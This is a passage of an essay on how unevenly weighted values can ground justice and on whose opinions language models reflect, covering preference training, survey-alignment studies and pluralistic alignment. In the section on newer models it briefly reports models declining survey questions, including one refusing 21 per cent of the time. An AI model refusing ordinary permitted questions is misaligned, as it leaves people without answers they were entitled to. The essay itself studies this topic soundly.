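People in an overlapping consensus share a conception of justice but hold it for different reasons, whereas people in an uneven pattern of values share the values but weigh them differently. This matters because a conception of justice also has to put political values in order. Rawls's conception gives basic liberties such as freedom of conscience strict priority over economic gains, so no increase in wealth can make up for losing one. A and B both rank benevolence first, but do not give it strict priority.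 If they did, both would choose the hostel, because it does more for benevolence than the patrols do.

Rawls wanted an overlapping consensus mainly on a constitution's essentials, such as voting rights and freedom of thought. He expected citizens to settle many other questions by voting. A town could therefore have such a consensus about its basic institutions and still argue about its square. If it settled the argument by a fair vote, the losers would have a reason to accept the result.

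For Rawls, an average of the weights people give to values would have no special authority. He refused to base a conception of justice on a balance between the doctrines people happen to hold, because he thought such a conception had to be defensible in its own right. But he did draw on shared ideas, building his conception from those he took to be latent in the public culture of democracies, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal.

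The philosopher Gerald Gaus asked for less common ground. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he argued that a "justificatory liberalism" could overcome the weaknesses of Rawls's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* classifies such theories by how they interpret one principle, that a coercive law is justified to a public only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Consensus theorists want these reasons to be ones that everyone can share, or at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists, including Gaus, allow each person to have a different reason. For example, a nurse may support a smoking ban on buses because smoke damages lungs, a strict Methodist because he thinks using tobacco is sinful, and the bus company's cleaner because she is tired of cigarettes burning the seats.

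Convergence lets groups that weigh values differently accept a plan without first agreeing on the weights. But every member of the public must have a good enough reason to accept it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gaus counts a reason only if it would survive sustained criticism and new information, and if other people can see why it is a good reason by the holder's own standards. If 95 per cent of a country put conformity first, that alone would not justify forcing the other 5 per cent to conform.

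Both theories concern what a state may impose. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how people with different principles manage to reach decisions. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argued that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. For example, three judges may agree that a landlord must return a deposit because the lease requires it, although one cares most about promises, another about efficient markets and the third about protecting tenants. Sunstein thinks such agreements promote stability and allow people to show one another respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that they are also common in democratic discussion outside the courts.

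The voters whom Prothro and Grigg questioned had the opposite kind of agreement. Nearly all of them endorsed free speech, but many would have stopped a speech against religion. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstract formulas helps people who disagree to write a constitution, and agreement on particular practices helps them live under it. So the voters in Ann Arbor agreed enough to put free speech into a constitution but not enough to decide who may use the town hall.

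Neither kind of agreement shows that the people who reach it are right. The three judges would all be mistaken if the lease were a forgery. The case for respecting their agreement is that people who must live together need to make decisions, and they can make many of them without first changing one another's views.

### Justice as faithfulness to shared meanings

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that shared values determine what justice requires in a given society. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) defends the book and sets out its argument. People create goods such as medicine, public office and honours together, and give them meaning in doing so. Once we understand what a good means to the people who have it, we can tell who should get it and why. If people think of a public office as something to earn by ability, a mayor who gives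 one to his nephew misuses it, even if the nephew needs the money.

The meanings of goods vary between societies. Bread can be food, the body of Christ or a sign of hospitality, so Walzer doubted that any list of goods could have the same importance everywhere. He also thought that success with one good should not give someone control of other goods. A rich person may own a yacht, but should not be able to buy a court's verdict, because money has nothing to do with what a verdict is for.

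Walzer used this approach to argue that Americans should receive medical care according to need. Many Americans disagree, so he seems to have no shared meaning to appeal to. Reiner answers that they share something deeper, the importance modern people attach to health and a long life. Few people today would choose, as Achilles did, a short and glorious life over a long and obscure one. Someone who wants to leave medicine to the market would have to deny that Americans care so much about living long, or explain how selling treatment to those who can pay is consistent with that concern.

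The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Walzer's theory in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. His first objection was that a society that argues about justice lacks the shared conventions the theory requires. The United States pays for some medical treatment for the poor, but gives them far less care than middle-class people buy for themselves. This record could be described as a commitment to meeting needs, with lapses, or as a commitment to the market, with exceptions. It could also express a more complicated principle under which the present mixture is exactly right.

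Dworkin also argued that a theory based on convention would be unacceptable even if the conventions were clear. On his reading, Walzer had to call a caste system just wherever tradition supported it, though Walzer complained that this was a very partial account of what he had written about caste. Dworkin, who called justice "our critic not our mirror," thought that people can always ask whether a settled practice is fair.

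Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He wrote that people who disagree within one tradition are interpreting something they have in common. For instance, nearly all Americans who quarrelled over affirmative action accepted that jobs have some connection with talent. Social critics can use such shared principles against existing practice, as when they complain that punishment falls on the poor and not on the guilty. He compared the critic to the ideal judge in Dworkin's own theory of law, who decides hard cases by finding the principles that underlie earlier decisions.

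Dworkin answered that the comparison worked against Walzer. When several principles fit the earlier decisions about equally well, Dworkin's ideal judge chooses the one closest to abstract justice, but Walzer had denied that justice exists apart from a society's conventions. Dworkin added that people who share a tradition at an abstract level can still disagree about what it requires in practice. American liberals and religious conservatives both believe that the state must treat everyone justly, but disagree sharply about whether it should regulate private morals. Anyone who says that one side understands the shared principle better is taking that side, and studying American customs won't show which side to take.

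Walzer returned to the question in his 1985 lectures, *Interpretation and Social Criticism*. He retold a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Eliezer, alone against his colleagues, calls for signs that he is right. A carob tree leaps into the air, a stream flows backwards, and a voice from heaven supports him. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the argument goes on. Walzer's point was that people can share a morality and still disagree about it, and that nothing outside their argument can end it.

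Walzer also denied that the best interpretation of a morality is the sum of everybody's interpretations. A good critic of a poem does not add up the reactions of all its readers, and she may see something that the others have all missed. So even if a society's own morality is the only authority it has, as Walzer believes, a survey of its members' values will not reveal what that morality requires.

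Walzer's reply succeeds against the charge that people who disagree share nothing. The two brothers who argued about their mother's care were interpreting a duty they both accepted. But Dworkin's question about what makes one interpretation better is especially hard to answer when people differ over weights. Studying what Americans mean by medicine may show that its purpose is to cure the sick, but it is hard to see how studying the meaning of security could show whether it deserves a weight of 0.25, as group A thinks, or 0.35, as group B does. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) similarly objected that Walzer takes too little account of social diversity and offers no clear method for resolving conflict.

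### Values shaped by having little

The people who do worst under an arrangement sometimes endorse it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster named this problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A person forms an adaptive preference in this way when she comes to want only what she can get.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen often cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. Sen concluded that people who have learned to expect little may not complain about severe deprivation. The survey asked about health rather than values, but low expectations could affect values in the same way. A woman who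 has never been free to make her own decisions may tell an interviewer that freedom matters little to her. If a government relied on her answer to justify restricting her freedom, it would be treating an effect of the restriction as a reason to keep it.

The objection from ideology is that some people gain from teaching others to be content. According to Reiner, critics of Walzer have argued that a society's shared understandings probably result from domination and therefore have no moral force. If schools and newspapers have taught porters that surgeons deserve ten times their pay, the porters' agreement does little to show that the gap is fair.

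All preferences have causes, including those of well-off people. A graduate who prizes independence may do so because her parents could always rescue her from its consequences. If the origins of a poor family's values were enough to discredit them, the same would be true of hers. Elster tried to separate adaptation from other kinds of change by asking how it happens. In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox doesn't notice that he is revising his view of the grapes to spare himself frustration. Someone who deliberately learns to enjoy a quiet life after an illness is doing what Elster called character planning. The distinction is useful, but researchers can't tell the two apart from questionnaire answers.

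If people weigh their values differently after gaining more options, this shows that their circumstances affected the weights, but not that the earlier weights were distorted. A poor family might put less weight on security after receiving a cash grant. Its earlier emphasis may have been a distortion caused by adapting to poverty, but the family may also have judged well both times, since a month's rent in the bank matters more to people who have no other savings. Rodman's value stretch, in which poor people come to think well of lesser success, is also open to both readings.

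People may also accept bad terms without believing in them. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may want to keep the peace in a household she depends on, and may be sure that her hunger matters as much as theirs. The philosopher Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often mistake such compromises for a change in values. She wanted development workers to discuss with people what they would want under better conditions, rather than assume that poverty had left them unable to judge.

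The objection from ideology is weaker if Abercrombie, Hill and Turner were right that subordinate classes never fully absorbed the dominant ideology, because then the rulers can't have planted all the values those classes hold. Walzer's reply is that rulers lose some control over a principle once they use it to justify themselves. "Morality is always potentially subversive of class and power", he writes. He thinks that moral progress has consisted less in finding new principles than in extending old ones to people they had left out. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848, for example, rewrote the American Declaration of Independence to state that all men and women are created equal.

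That reply depends on what the shared values are. The women at Seneca Falls could appeal to a principle of equality that their opponents had already proclaimed. In a society whose official principles ranked people by birth, a reformer would find much less support in the shared values, and Dworkin's demand for a standard outside convention would be harder to resist.

### What agreement could prove

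Whether agreement can show that a value is correct depends on what makes a moral claim true, which is a question in metaethics. Relativists, constructivists and realists answer it differently, so they would draw different conclusions from the same survey.

One kind of moral relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society's standards. On this view, agreement has great authority because it helps to set those standards. But relativists face a problem when groups weigh shared values differently. If the town's standards consist only of what A and B share, there is no truth about whether to build the hostel. If each group has its own standards, the hostel is right for A and wrong for B, even though the town must make one decision for both. A survey that finds disagreement also does not prove relativism, since people disagree about the causes of cancer and we do not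 conclude that those causes depend on whom we ask.

Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true if people would arrive at it through a suitable procedure of reasoning. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which position in society they would occupy. T. M. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Both appeal to the agreement that people would reach under the right conditions. Actual agreement supplies starting points and may suggest what people would accept, but the procedure can overturn it. A banker behind the veil, for example, could not favour the weights that suit bankers, because he would not know his own occupation. If the procedure still allows a range of weights, a constructivist would say that more than one choice is permissible.

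Realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. For them agreement can only be evidence, like the agreement of witnesses, and its strength depends on whether the witnesses saw the event for themselves. Suppose it is equally likely, before anyone is asked, that benevolence does or does not matter more than tradition, and that each person has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. If three people judge independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

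0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.77.

If two of them copied the first, the probability stays at 0.60. Similarly, agreement among people who attended the same sort of school and read the same newspapers is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. A realist should give more weight to a view that cleaners and lawyers both reach from different experience, and more still to the order of values that Schwartz and Bardi found in most nations.

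Even that evidence has another explanation, because the human needs from which Schwartz derived his ten values would produce wide agreement whether or not any moral truths existed. The philosopher Sharon Street made a similar argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If evolution shaped our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, she argued, realists need to explain why those values should also happen to be true. Realists have offered several explanations, for instance that surviving is itself usually good, so values that promote survival tend to be sound. Berlin's pluralism raises a further difficulty, because if there is no single correct set of weights, agreement can't be evidence for one.

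### Common ground under uneven weights

The town can make some progress without settling any of this. Sen showed how to rank options when people agree only on a range of acceptable weights. One option ranks above another if it does better under every weighting in the range. If each option does better under some weightings, the two remain unranked.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagined three children who each want a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Most people see merit in all three claims but disagree about which should win. But if a fourth child couldn't play, had plenty of toys and hadn't helped make the flute, nobody who cared only about those three considerations would give it to her, however they weighed them.

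The council has considered two plans for the square. Suppose an architect suggests a third, for a smaller hostel in a restored house, with a night warden.

| | Benevolence | Security | Tradition | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostel | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.75 | 4.65 |
| Patrols and restoration | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.35 |
| Small hostel with a warden | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.45 | 6.15 |

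The small hostel beats the original hostel by 0.70 points for A and by 1.50 for B. It also wins for any mixture of their weights. If A's weights make up a share *m* of the mixture and B's the rest, the small hostel's lead is

0.70*m* + 1.50(1 − *m*),

which always lies between 0.70 and 1.50. The council can therefore prefer the small hostel without deciding how much influence each group should have. Each group also has reasons of its own to accept it, as Gaus would require.

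The original hostel and the patrols stay unranked, because A still prefers the hostel and B still prefers the patrols. If the small hostel proved too expensive, the council would need another way to choose between the other two plans, perhaps a vote.

The small hostel scores higher than the patrols whatever the weights, since it does better on benevolence and equally well on the other two values. Its lead over the original hostel depends on the weights, because the original hostel scores one point more on benevolence. A resident who gives benevolence a weight of 0.80, security 0.12 and tradition 0.08 would score the original hostel at 6.88 and the small one at 6.72. She ranks the values in the same order as everyone else, so a shared order does not guarantee that the small hostel scores highest. Everyone who gives benevolence a weight below two thirds prefers the small hostel.

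The council would therefore have to decide whether to allow her weights. Some members of A may well hold similar ones, since A's weights are averages. If the council excluded hers just because they are unusual, it would be assuming that popularity gives weights authority, which is the point in dispute. If it allowed every possible set of weights, it could rank one plan above another only when the first was at least as good on every value. Sen hoped that public discussion, open to criticism from outsiders as well as members, would narrow the range by exposing weights that people could not defend.

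The method also assumes that both groups accept the same scores. If A's members believed that a hostel would make the square safer and gave it 6 for security instead of 2, its total for A would rise to 6.75, above the small hostel's 6.45. The method further assumes that the scores are comparable, so that a point of security can make up for some fraction of a point of benevolence. On the radical reading of Berlin, nobody can compare values in this way, so the totals mean nothing and the council could say only that the small hostel is better than the patrols.

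## Whose emphasis do language models reflect?

A resident who can't choose between the hostel and the patrols may ask a chatbot, and any advice it gives will put some weight on benevolence and some on security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening messages from real chats and found a conflict between values in 25 per cent of those that asked for personal advice. A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The model has no class or upbringing of its own, so any emphasis in its answers comes from the people whose writing, rules and judgements went into its training.

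### Text, rules and raters

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. Views that are common in the text become likely in the model's answers. The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to a range of models, including Talkie, which was trained only on text written before 1931. According to an extract quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), Talkie rated God as extremely important and called itself "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and its answers favoured law and order more than those of any leading model.

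Developers also write rules for models to follow. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and developers then train it on the results. Whoever writes the list decides which principles take priority. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that found models leaning towards the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. The rules may not fully explain this, since companies in different countries may also train on different text.

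Preference training adds the judgements of paid annotators, who pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second program learns from these choices to give answers a score, called the reward, and developers adjust the model until its answers earn high rewards. The annotators' values affect their choices, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should favour.

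Preference training can also turn a narrow majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that puts security first, and 40 per cent prefer one that puts independence first. In the standard model of such choices, the two answers' rewards differ by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the language model gave each answer half the time before training, the odds of the security answer afterwards are 0.60/0.40 raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. When *β* is 1, the model gives the security answer 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. When *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the share rises to 98 per cent.

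### Nine early models and sixty groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it in each of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 when the two distributions match, and it falls the further answers would have to move along the scale to make them match. For example, half of a group might choose the first of four options and half the third, while a model always chooses the first. Half of the model's answers would then have to move two steps, an average of one step per answer out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

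The table compares two OpenAI models. Davinci had learned only from text, and text-davinci-003 had also had preference training.

| Respondents | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Davinci's answers were closer to those of the poorest respondents than the richest, while the reverse was true of text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-003 matched all four groups less closely than davinci did, and the drop was smaller for the rich and the liberal. One reason for the drop is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. For instance, it put nearly all of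 its probability on approval of Joe Biden, whereas real Democrats are more divided. A low *β* produces this kind of exaggeration, although the two models may have differed in other ways too.

OpenAI's preference-trained models most closely matched groups that resembled the annotators the company had described in 2022, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. All nine models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The resemblance suggests that the annotators influenced OpenAI's models, but Santurkar and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the data behind the company's commercial models. Preference training also doesn't always move a model toward groups like these annotators. AI21's preference-trained model kept much the same pattern as the models that had learned only from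 text.

### What newer models match

Companies have long since replaced those nine models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made the fullest recent comparison by social position in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times, took the most common answer and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On a question with six options, a respondent's score falls by one sixth for each point between their answer and the model's.

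People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed more with the models. People with doctorates agreed noticeably more than those with master's degrees. Religious people agreed less than non-religious people. The gaps in the table are averages over the ten models.

| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap in score | Same gap in points on a six-point question |
|---|---|---|---|
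| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.54 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| People most comfortable on their household's income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.06 |

A gap of about a quarter of a point is modest, but it recurs across several measures of financial comfort. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, and people who spent the least time online matched better than average, as did those who spent the most. These results don't fit the idea that models reflect the values of a metropolitan elite. Age had no consistent effect, as some models were closer to the young and others to the old.

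The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, a wider spread than between any two groups. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, partly because of how the score works. On a five-point question, a midpoint answer is never more than two points from anyone's, so it always scores at least 0.6, while an answer at one end can score as low as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to choose midpoints, so its high score may reflect caution more than any resemblance to Europeans. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' tendency to choose extreme answers couldn't explain most of the differences between groups.

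The tilt towards richer and better educated people that Santurkar and colleagues found in some American models also appears in French and Chinese models when researchers compare them with Europeans. These two studies cannot show whether the tilt has grown, because they used different scores, questions and countries. Refusals have become more common in some models. The 2023 models hardly ever declined a question, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 declined 21 per cent of the time. Wightman and colleagues had to leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them controversial or about particular institutions.

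Newer models also match average opinion better. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gives GPT-5 the highest average score across countries, 0.86, and GPT-3.5 one of the lowest. But a model could match a country's average perfectly while being much closer to the opinions of its graduates than to those of its manual workers.

Models also differ from one another on particular issues. *MillStone* (2025) lists twelve controversies on which the share of answers taking a given side differed by more than 80 percentage points between the highest and lowest model. On gun control, the extremes were 98.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 14.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4, both made by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 often declined to take sides, so some of these gaps may not reflect opposing opinions. On religion, Why Evolution Is True describes xAI's Grok as an exception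 to the secular answers that most models gave The Economist.

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models do not consistently favour any group. They used the term "machine bias" for a pattern in which the groups that are misrepresented vary by model and topic. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis and added newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Each prompt described a person by traits such as country, age, education and marital status, and the model answered as that person about happiness, politics, religious attendance or trust. The models came fairly close to the groups' real answers, with a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1. But the median was 0.06 on a second score, which is 1 when the groups that differ most in real life also differ most in the model's answers. For instance, a model might give different answers for married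 and single people on a question where the real difference is between old and young people.

These results are compatible with the tilt towards the better off. Wightman and colleagues measured the models' default answers, without asking them to imitate anyone, while da Silva and colleagues measured impersonations. A model's default answers can lean towards the opinions of graduates even if the model imitates graduates poorly.

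### Do shared opinions mean shared priorities?

Most of these studies measure agreement with opinions, and people with the same values often hold different opinions. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and homosexuality account for much of the gap between religious and secular people. People with different levels of education also differ more on such questions than on basic values. A model whose answers about same-sex couples matched those of graduates could still rank benevolence highest and power lowest, as nearly everyone does.

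The reasons behind a model's recommendation can be unclear in the same way. A model that recommends the hostel, as group A does, may weigh the values as A does, or it may weigh them as B does but believe that the hostel makes the square much safer. An audit that recorded only the recommendation would count it as evidence of A's emphasis in both cases.

Wightman and colleagues separately analysed Schwartz's 21 portraits, which come closer to measuring priorities. For the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and two of the three Mistral models, a respondent's country explained much less of the agreement on the portraits than on the full set of questions. The broader audit therefore probably measures national politics in part. However, the main breakdown by education and income pools all the questions, so it can't show whether the models share graduates' priorities or only their opinions.

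Even a score for agreement across every portrait can miss differences in priorities. Suppose a model rates benevolence, security and tradition at 5 each. One respondent rates them 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 5 and 6. Each differs from the model by two points in total, so both get a score of 0.89, although their priorities are opposite and the model's ratings show none. To compare priorities, researchers would have to centre the ratings first, as GESIS recommends for people.

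Studies that measure models' value profiles mostly compare them with people in general. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire diverged from human ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with World Values Survey respondents on the ten basic values and also concludes that the two differ. It sorts the respondents into five types that occur in every country but in different proportions, much as Magun and colleagues found in Europe. These comparisons don't show which social stratum a model most resembles, because a model that differs from people in general could be equally far from every stratum.

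Researchers can use stories instead of questionnaires to look for values. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models wrote morals for stories, and two models then judged which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o labelled 36 per cent of the human morals as expressing none of the ten, compared with 3 per cent of the models' morals. For Gemini, the figures were 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Both judges found the models' morals more openly about values, but they disagreed so much about the human morals that any ranking of values based on such labels would depend heavily on the judge.

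The evidence that current models favour the opinions of better-off people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they favour those people's priorities. To test whether models favour those priorities too, researchers could give them the portraits, centre the answers and compare the resulting profile with those of managers and cleaners in the same country.

### Changing who gives the feedback

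If annotators' values matter, different annotators should produce different models. To study this, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data set (2024), in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries held live conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants differed in what they talked about and which answers they preferred, and the researchers concluded that it matters whose feedback developers use.

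More varied annotators can help only if the answers they see are varied too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites later research that compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variety in the models' preferences than in the people's. If both answers advise a young woman to keep her secure job, an annotator who would have told her to leave cannot record that preference.

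Ali and colleagues then trained models on feedback from particular groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They generated the answers with a model without safety filters so that some would be offensive. Men found the same answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more so than white participants did.

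The researchers trained separate versions of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Versions trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with training on men's. Each group's ratings affected only the quality being rated, so a model trained on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not score higher on emotional awareness.

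This is good evidence that differences between raters carry over into models, but not that liberal feedback makes a model better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and because it was itself trained on preferences, its scores may reflect some annotators' idea of emotional awareness. They agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, which reduces this problem. The experiment compared people by gender, politics and ethnicity, so it doesn't show how a model trained on cleaners' ratings would differ from one trained on managers' ratings. Raters within each group often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model trained on women's ratings does not represent women in general.

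How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. At least one rater disagreed with the others on about 85 per cent of the answers, and the researchers tried five ways of handling these disagreements.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
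| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The last row supports this only weakly, because raters were unanimous on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, which left little to learn from. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, since both methods give one rating per answer. When two raters call an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, averaging keeps some of the third opinion, which majority voting discards.

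Other technical choices had effects of a similar size. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers cut toxicity by 0.159, and one that scores several answers to the same prompt cut it by 0.020. Engineers who choose a method for its efficiency may therefore unknowingly change how much weight a minority of raters gets. Developers can also adjust a finished model's emphasis to suit its user, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did using people's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire.

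### From survey answers to advice

A model's survey answers would mean little if a small change in wording could reverse them. Santurkar and colleagues reworded their prompts and shuffled the options, and their main results held. But some models give different answers when the same question is repeated. In tests by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 per cent of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. Taking the most common answer hides this variation, but the pattern across groups remained when the researchers accounted for it. Wightman and colleagues asked only in English, and The Economist found that answers can depend on the language of the question. A Bulgarian who writes in Bulgarian may therefore get answers that fit her better or worse than the European figures suggest.

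A model's survey answers may be stable and still not predict its advice well. Few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6, as a survey does, rather than ask whether to move back home to look after their father. What the model leaves out of its advice may show which values it emphasizes. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in ordinary conversation.

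Religion is one subject on which researchers have tested models' advice directly. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put 150 questions about subjects such as grief and marriage to 27 models. Some of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. The models often left religion out, for instance by not suggesting a talk with a pastor, rabbi or imam. The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion.

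The four universities behind the study all have religious ties, and an adviser may leave out church only to avoid preaching to a stranger. Still, the result is consistent with the European survey, in which religious people agreed less with the models, and a multiple-choice question could not have detected the omission. For example, a widow who asks a model how to cope with her first Christmas alone may get sensible suggestions about friends, counselling and exercise, and not notice that it didn't mention her congregation.

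## How can an AI system represent values that are shared unevenly?

A chatbot could have served the widow better by listing her congregation beside friends and counselling, by asking about her faith and answering in keeping with it, or by bringing up religion as often as people in her country would. Researchers treat these as separate aims that suit different tasks in pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ instead of one averaged set of preferences. A town that must choose between a hostel and patrols also needs a rule for combining its residents' priorities. Preference training already applies such a rule, though developers may never have chosen it on purpose.

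### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined the three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

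This aim suits advice. A resident who can't decide about the town square could read the case for the hostel, the case for the patrols, and which priorities favour each, then apply her own weights. Deciding which views are reasonable is difficult. A model can create a false balance by giving a fringe opinion as much space as a common one, or neglect a minority by omitting its view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the language models of 2024 did this badly. An earlier system collected views from several specialised models and used another model to merge them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single small model to produce the range of views.

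A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective on request, which suits drafting. If a member of group B wants to write to the council against the hostel, she needs an argument based on security and tradition, and a balanced survey of opinion would not help her. The model has to adopt the group's reasons as well as its conclusion. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied decisions in organisations and reports that, in one field, models got similar shares of decisions right but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Similarly, a model might oppose the hostel, as group B does, but argue from its cost, and that argument would fail if a donor offered to pay.

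A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. Researchers can use one to test a questionnaire before they pay for a survey, but it is a poor adviser. If 60 per cent of residents favour the hostel and 40 per cent favour the patrols, a model that recommends the two plans in those proportions, whoever is asking, will match a resident's preference 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always recommended the hostel would do so 60 per cent of the time.

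None of these aims is enough for a decision that must come out one way. A council deciding whether to build a hostel could use a distributional model to estimate how many residents hold each view, and an Overton-pluralistic one to check that it has heard the arguments. But if residents were split 60 to 40, the council would still have to approve or reject the whole hostel.

### Three rules for one square

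Suppose the small hostel with a warden has proved too expensive, and 60 per cent of the residents belong to group A. The council could average the two groups' scores for each plan, weighting each group by its share of the town. It could hold a vote. Or it could compare the lower of the two scores for each plan and pick the plan where that score is highest, a rule known as max-min.

| Rule | Hostel | Patrols and restoration | Choice |
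|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 5.31 | 5.29 | Hostel |
| Majority vote | 60% | 40% | Hostel |
| Highest score for the worse-off group | 4.65 | 5.25 | Patrols |

The hostel's average is 0.6 × 5.75 + 0.4 × 4.65 = 5.31, and the patrols' is 0.6 × 5.25 + 0.4 × 5.35 = 5.29. The averages are close because B's members care more about the outcome: each loses 0.70 points if the council builds the hostel, while each member of A loses 0.50 if it doesn't. If A's share of the town fell below 58 per cent, the patrols would have the higher average, but the hostel would keep winning the vote until A lost its majority. Under max-min, the size of the groups makes no difference, so the patrols would win even if A made up 99 per cent of the town.

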